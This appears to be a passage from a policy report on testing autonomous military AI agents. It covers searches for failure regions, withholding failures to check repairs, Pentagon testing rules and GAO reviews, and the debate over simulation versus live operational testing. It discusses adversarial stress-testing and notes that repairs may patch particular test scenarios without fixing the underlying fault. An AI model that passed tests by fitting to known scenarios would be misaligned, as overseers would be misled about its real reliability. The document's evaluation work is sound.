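Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many failure regions there are. If each finds ten and eight of them are the same, there are probably not many more, and the usual estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100, though a single match makes it very rough. Both searches tend to find the same easy regions, which makes the estimate too low.

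The tester can also withhold some failures from the developers to check their repairs. Suppose the developers receive 10 of 20 confirmed failures, and the repaired agent passes all 10 of those scenarios but only three of the 10 withheld. The developers have probably patched particular scenarios without correcting the cause. Go programs retrained on known attacks similarly remained vulnerable to new variations. Withholding a dangerous failure for long would be irresponsible, but a few days is enough for this check.

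Replaying old failures is therefore only the first step of a retest. The tester also needs to run a new search, because the repair may have moved the failure region. Estimating the new failure probability requires fresh random runs from the operational distribution.

### When results expire

The results of a search apply to one version of the agent, with one set of sensors, against one kind of opponent. Changing any of these changes the function that the search explored.

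| Change | What it alters | What the tester can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Software update or retraining | The agent's score, possibly in every scenario | Old failures, as scenarios to replay |
| New sensor | The agent's inputs, and the accuracy of the simulator's sensor model | Earlier checks of flight physics |
| New enemy tactic | Scores against that enemy, and how often each scenario occurs | Results against older tactics that the enemy still uses |
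| New theatre of operations | How often each scenario occurs | Old scores with new weights, if terrain and weather are within the range searched |

Seif, Sonanis and colleagues contrast AI-enabled systems with traditional equipment, which can usually move from component tests to operational tests without going back. These systems may keep changing between development and fielding, so testers have to revisit earlier phases.

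Rather than waste effort repeating every test after a small update, a tester can run the old and new versions of the agent through the same 100 scenarios, drawn from the operational distribution, with the same random seeds. If both versions produce the same outcome in every scenario, the rule of three puts the share of scenarios with changed outcomes below about 3 per cent. That may be reassuring after a minor correction, but the test could still miss a new failure region that has a probability of 0.02.

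Pentagon officials have tried to define when a counter-drone weapon needs a new safety review. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services in September 2026 not to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also reuse one another's test results. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy of the order in November.

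The rule is sensible for a radar whose design stays the same. For a decision agent, it is hard to tell whether a change is material without running the tests that the rule is meant to avoid. Retraining can alter behaviour in scenarios that the developers did not intend to affect, so testers should presume that retraining is a material change.

### What US rules require

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing, so that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. After changes, testers must also repeat earlier tests to check that safety features still work, which is called regression testing.

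A separate law, in Title 10 of the US Code, has long defined operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions by typical military users. Large programmes must complete this testing before full-rate production, and an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation doesn't count. Simulations can supplement live data, under the validation rules in the department's 2024 manual. A failure search can therefore help plan an operational test or explain its results, but can't replace one.

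At a Senate hearing in May 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reports. According to The Cipher Brief, he added that the rules will have to account for different levels of risk and will change more often than before. No revised version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* summarises a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO compared the Pentagon's general test policies with the practice of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, and use digital twins, which are simulations kept up to date with data from the real product. The policies for the Pentagon's costliest programmes largely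 lacked these practices. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which funded the Purdue research, independently checks whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He argued that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

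Published figures for the cut differ because some count authorised posts and others count people. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which only 82 were filled. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. In February 2026 it included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route.

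Some of the removed programmes had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. Still, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts limit how deeply and broadly the office can oversee testing. Staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which is one of the hardest parts of a combat simulator to validate. GAO warns that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but doesn't identify a case where this has happened.

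Outsiders can also see less now that the office has taken its annual reports off its public website, a move two members of Congress protested in August 2026. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is reasonable for a detailed list of failure points, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw reports that had been public for years, since anyone interested could already have copied them.

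### The October 2026 review and the new standard of evidence

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a second review, of how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including tools that identify targets. KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports these answers:

- Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
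- Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Identifying a risk is a good sign, because a team that reports none may not have looked. The answers on monitoring are more worrying, because without monitoring nobody can measure how the system's real failure rate differs from the simulated one, or notice when a new enemy tactic has made the test results obsolete.

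The Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan by April 2026, and the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO recommended filling the staffing gaps and giving the Pentagon's responsible-AI council a formal charter. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations.

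Project Agincourt is setting up a US command for autonomous warfare. Five days after the review, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter that MeriTalk quotes, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They added that no system would be declared ready on paper.

This standard has the advantage of real hardware and human opponents, but a competition may involve too few trials to separate good systems from lucky ones. If one drone succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and another in 11, the gap may be luck, since two equally good drones would differ by at least that much about 40 per cent of the time. Combat records are also biased, because commanders will tend to use a system where they expect it to work. And nobody can rerun a lost battle under identical conditions, as they could a simulation, to find out why the agent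 failed.

It is partly unsettled who will run these tests. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment together. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests, though the House had not adopted the provision. A command that uses the weapons has a strong interest in learning about their faults, but the project's leaders also aim to have the command working by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). An evaluator outside the command would have less reason to overlook a fault that threatened that date.

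### The case for simulation at scale

Putting an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate requires about 3,000 fights in a row without a failure, which take just over eight days to simulate. At two live fights a day, the same number would take more than four years, and the next software update would make most of the results obsolete.

Some tests can't be done live. Nobody will fire real missiles at a crewed aircraft to see how an agent reacts, and a force may not want to reveal its best jamming on a range that an adversary can watch. Live trials also only imitate combat, with safety rules, simulated weapons and friendly crews playing the enemy. On this view, live trials and simulators are both imperfect models of war, but a tester can run a simulator thousands of times, replay runs exactly and search for failures.

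Delay also has a drawback. If troops wait four years for proof that an agent is reliable, they spend those years fighting with whatever it would have replaced.

### The case for operational testing

Even a million simulated passes do not reduce the discrepancy between simulation and reality. Operational testing can reveal causes of failure that nobody modelled or listed beforehand, as it did in the Mojave exercise.

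Operators are also part of the fielded system. An agent may fail because a tired crew misunderstands its display, or because a commander sends it somewhere it was never meant to go. Typical users make such mistakes in field tests, but a simulation includes only the operator mistakes that a programmer wrote into it.

Simulation results also depend on who chooses the parameters, the pass mark and the operational distribution. A developer under pressure can choose favourable ones without lying. An independent field test leaves less room for this, although its designers also choose the scenarios. Trust in a weapon requires evidence that its maker couldn't arrange, and on this view only an independent operational test provides it.

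### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept the arithmetic about 3,000 runs. They disagree about whether a simulated pass counts as one of them.

Suppose a tester draws scenarios at random, runs each one both live and in simulation, and makes no assumption that the simulator is right. Many extra simulated runs can still help, by correcting for a lucky or unlucky draw of live scenarios. If r is now the correlation between simulated and live results, the number of live trials needed for a given precision falls to this share of the original number:

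1 − r²

If simulated results have a correlation of 0.9 with live results, 19 live trials combined with simulation give as precise an estimate as 100 live trials alone, but at a correlation of 0.3 it takes 91. Wins and losses tend to give low correlations because luck affects each live result. Suppose the real chance of winning averages 0.70 across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Even a perfect simulator's win rates would then have a correlation of only 0.33 with single live results, and the tester would still need 89 live trials. Luck has less effect on measurements such as detection range or turn rate, so a few live trials can check the simulator's predictions of them much better.

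Supporters of simulation will object, correctly, that under this calculation even a perfect simulator would replace almost no live trials. The dispute is over whether to assume that the discrepancy is small. Simulation can replace nearly all the live trials if we make that assumption, but very few if we don't. The assumption is easier to defend for flight physics than for enemy tactics, so the number of live trials that simulation can replace may differ between two failures of the same agent.

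The two sides also disagree about where the important failures come from. If most arise from unusual combinations of known conditions, such as short range with a large sensor error, a search can find far more of them than field trials can. But even a few field trials have the advantage if most failures come from conditions that nobody thought to model.

They also view risk differently. Hegseth has said that the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That trade is defensible for a cheap reconnaissance drone, because a failure loses only the drone and its developers can correct the fault within a week. It is much harder to defend for an agent that chooses when to fire near friendly troops, because the first live failure may kill someone.
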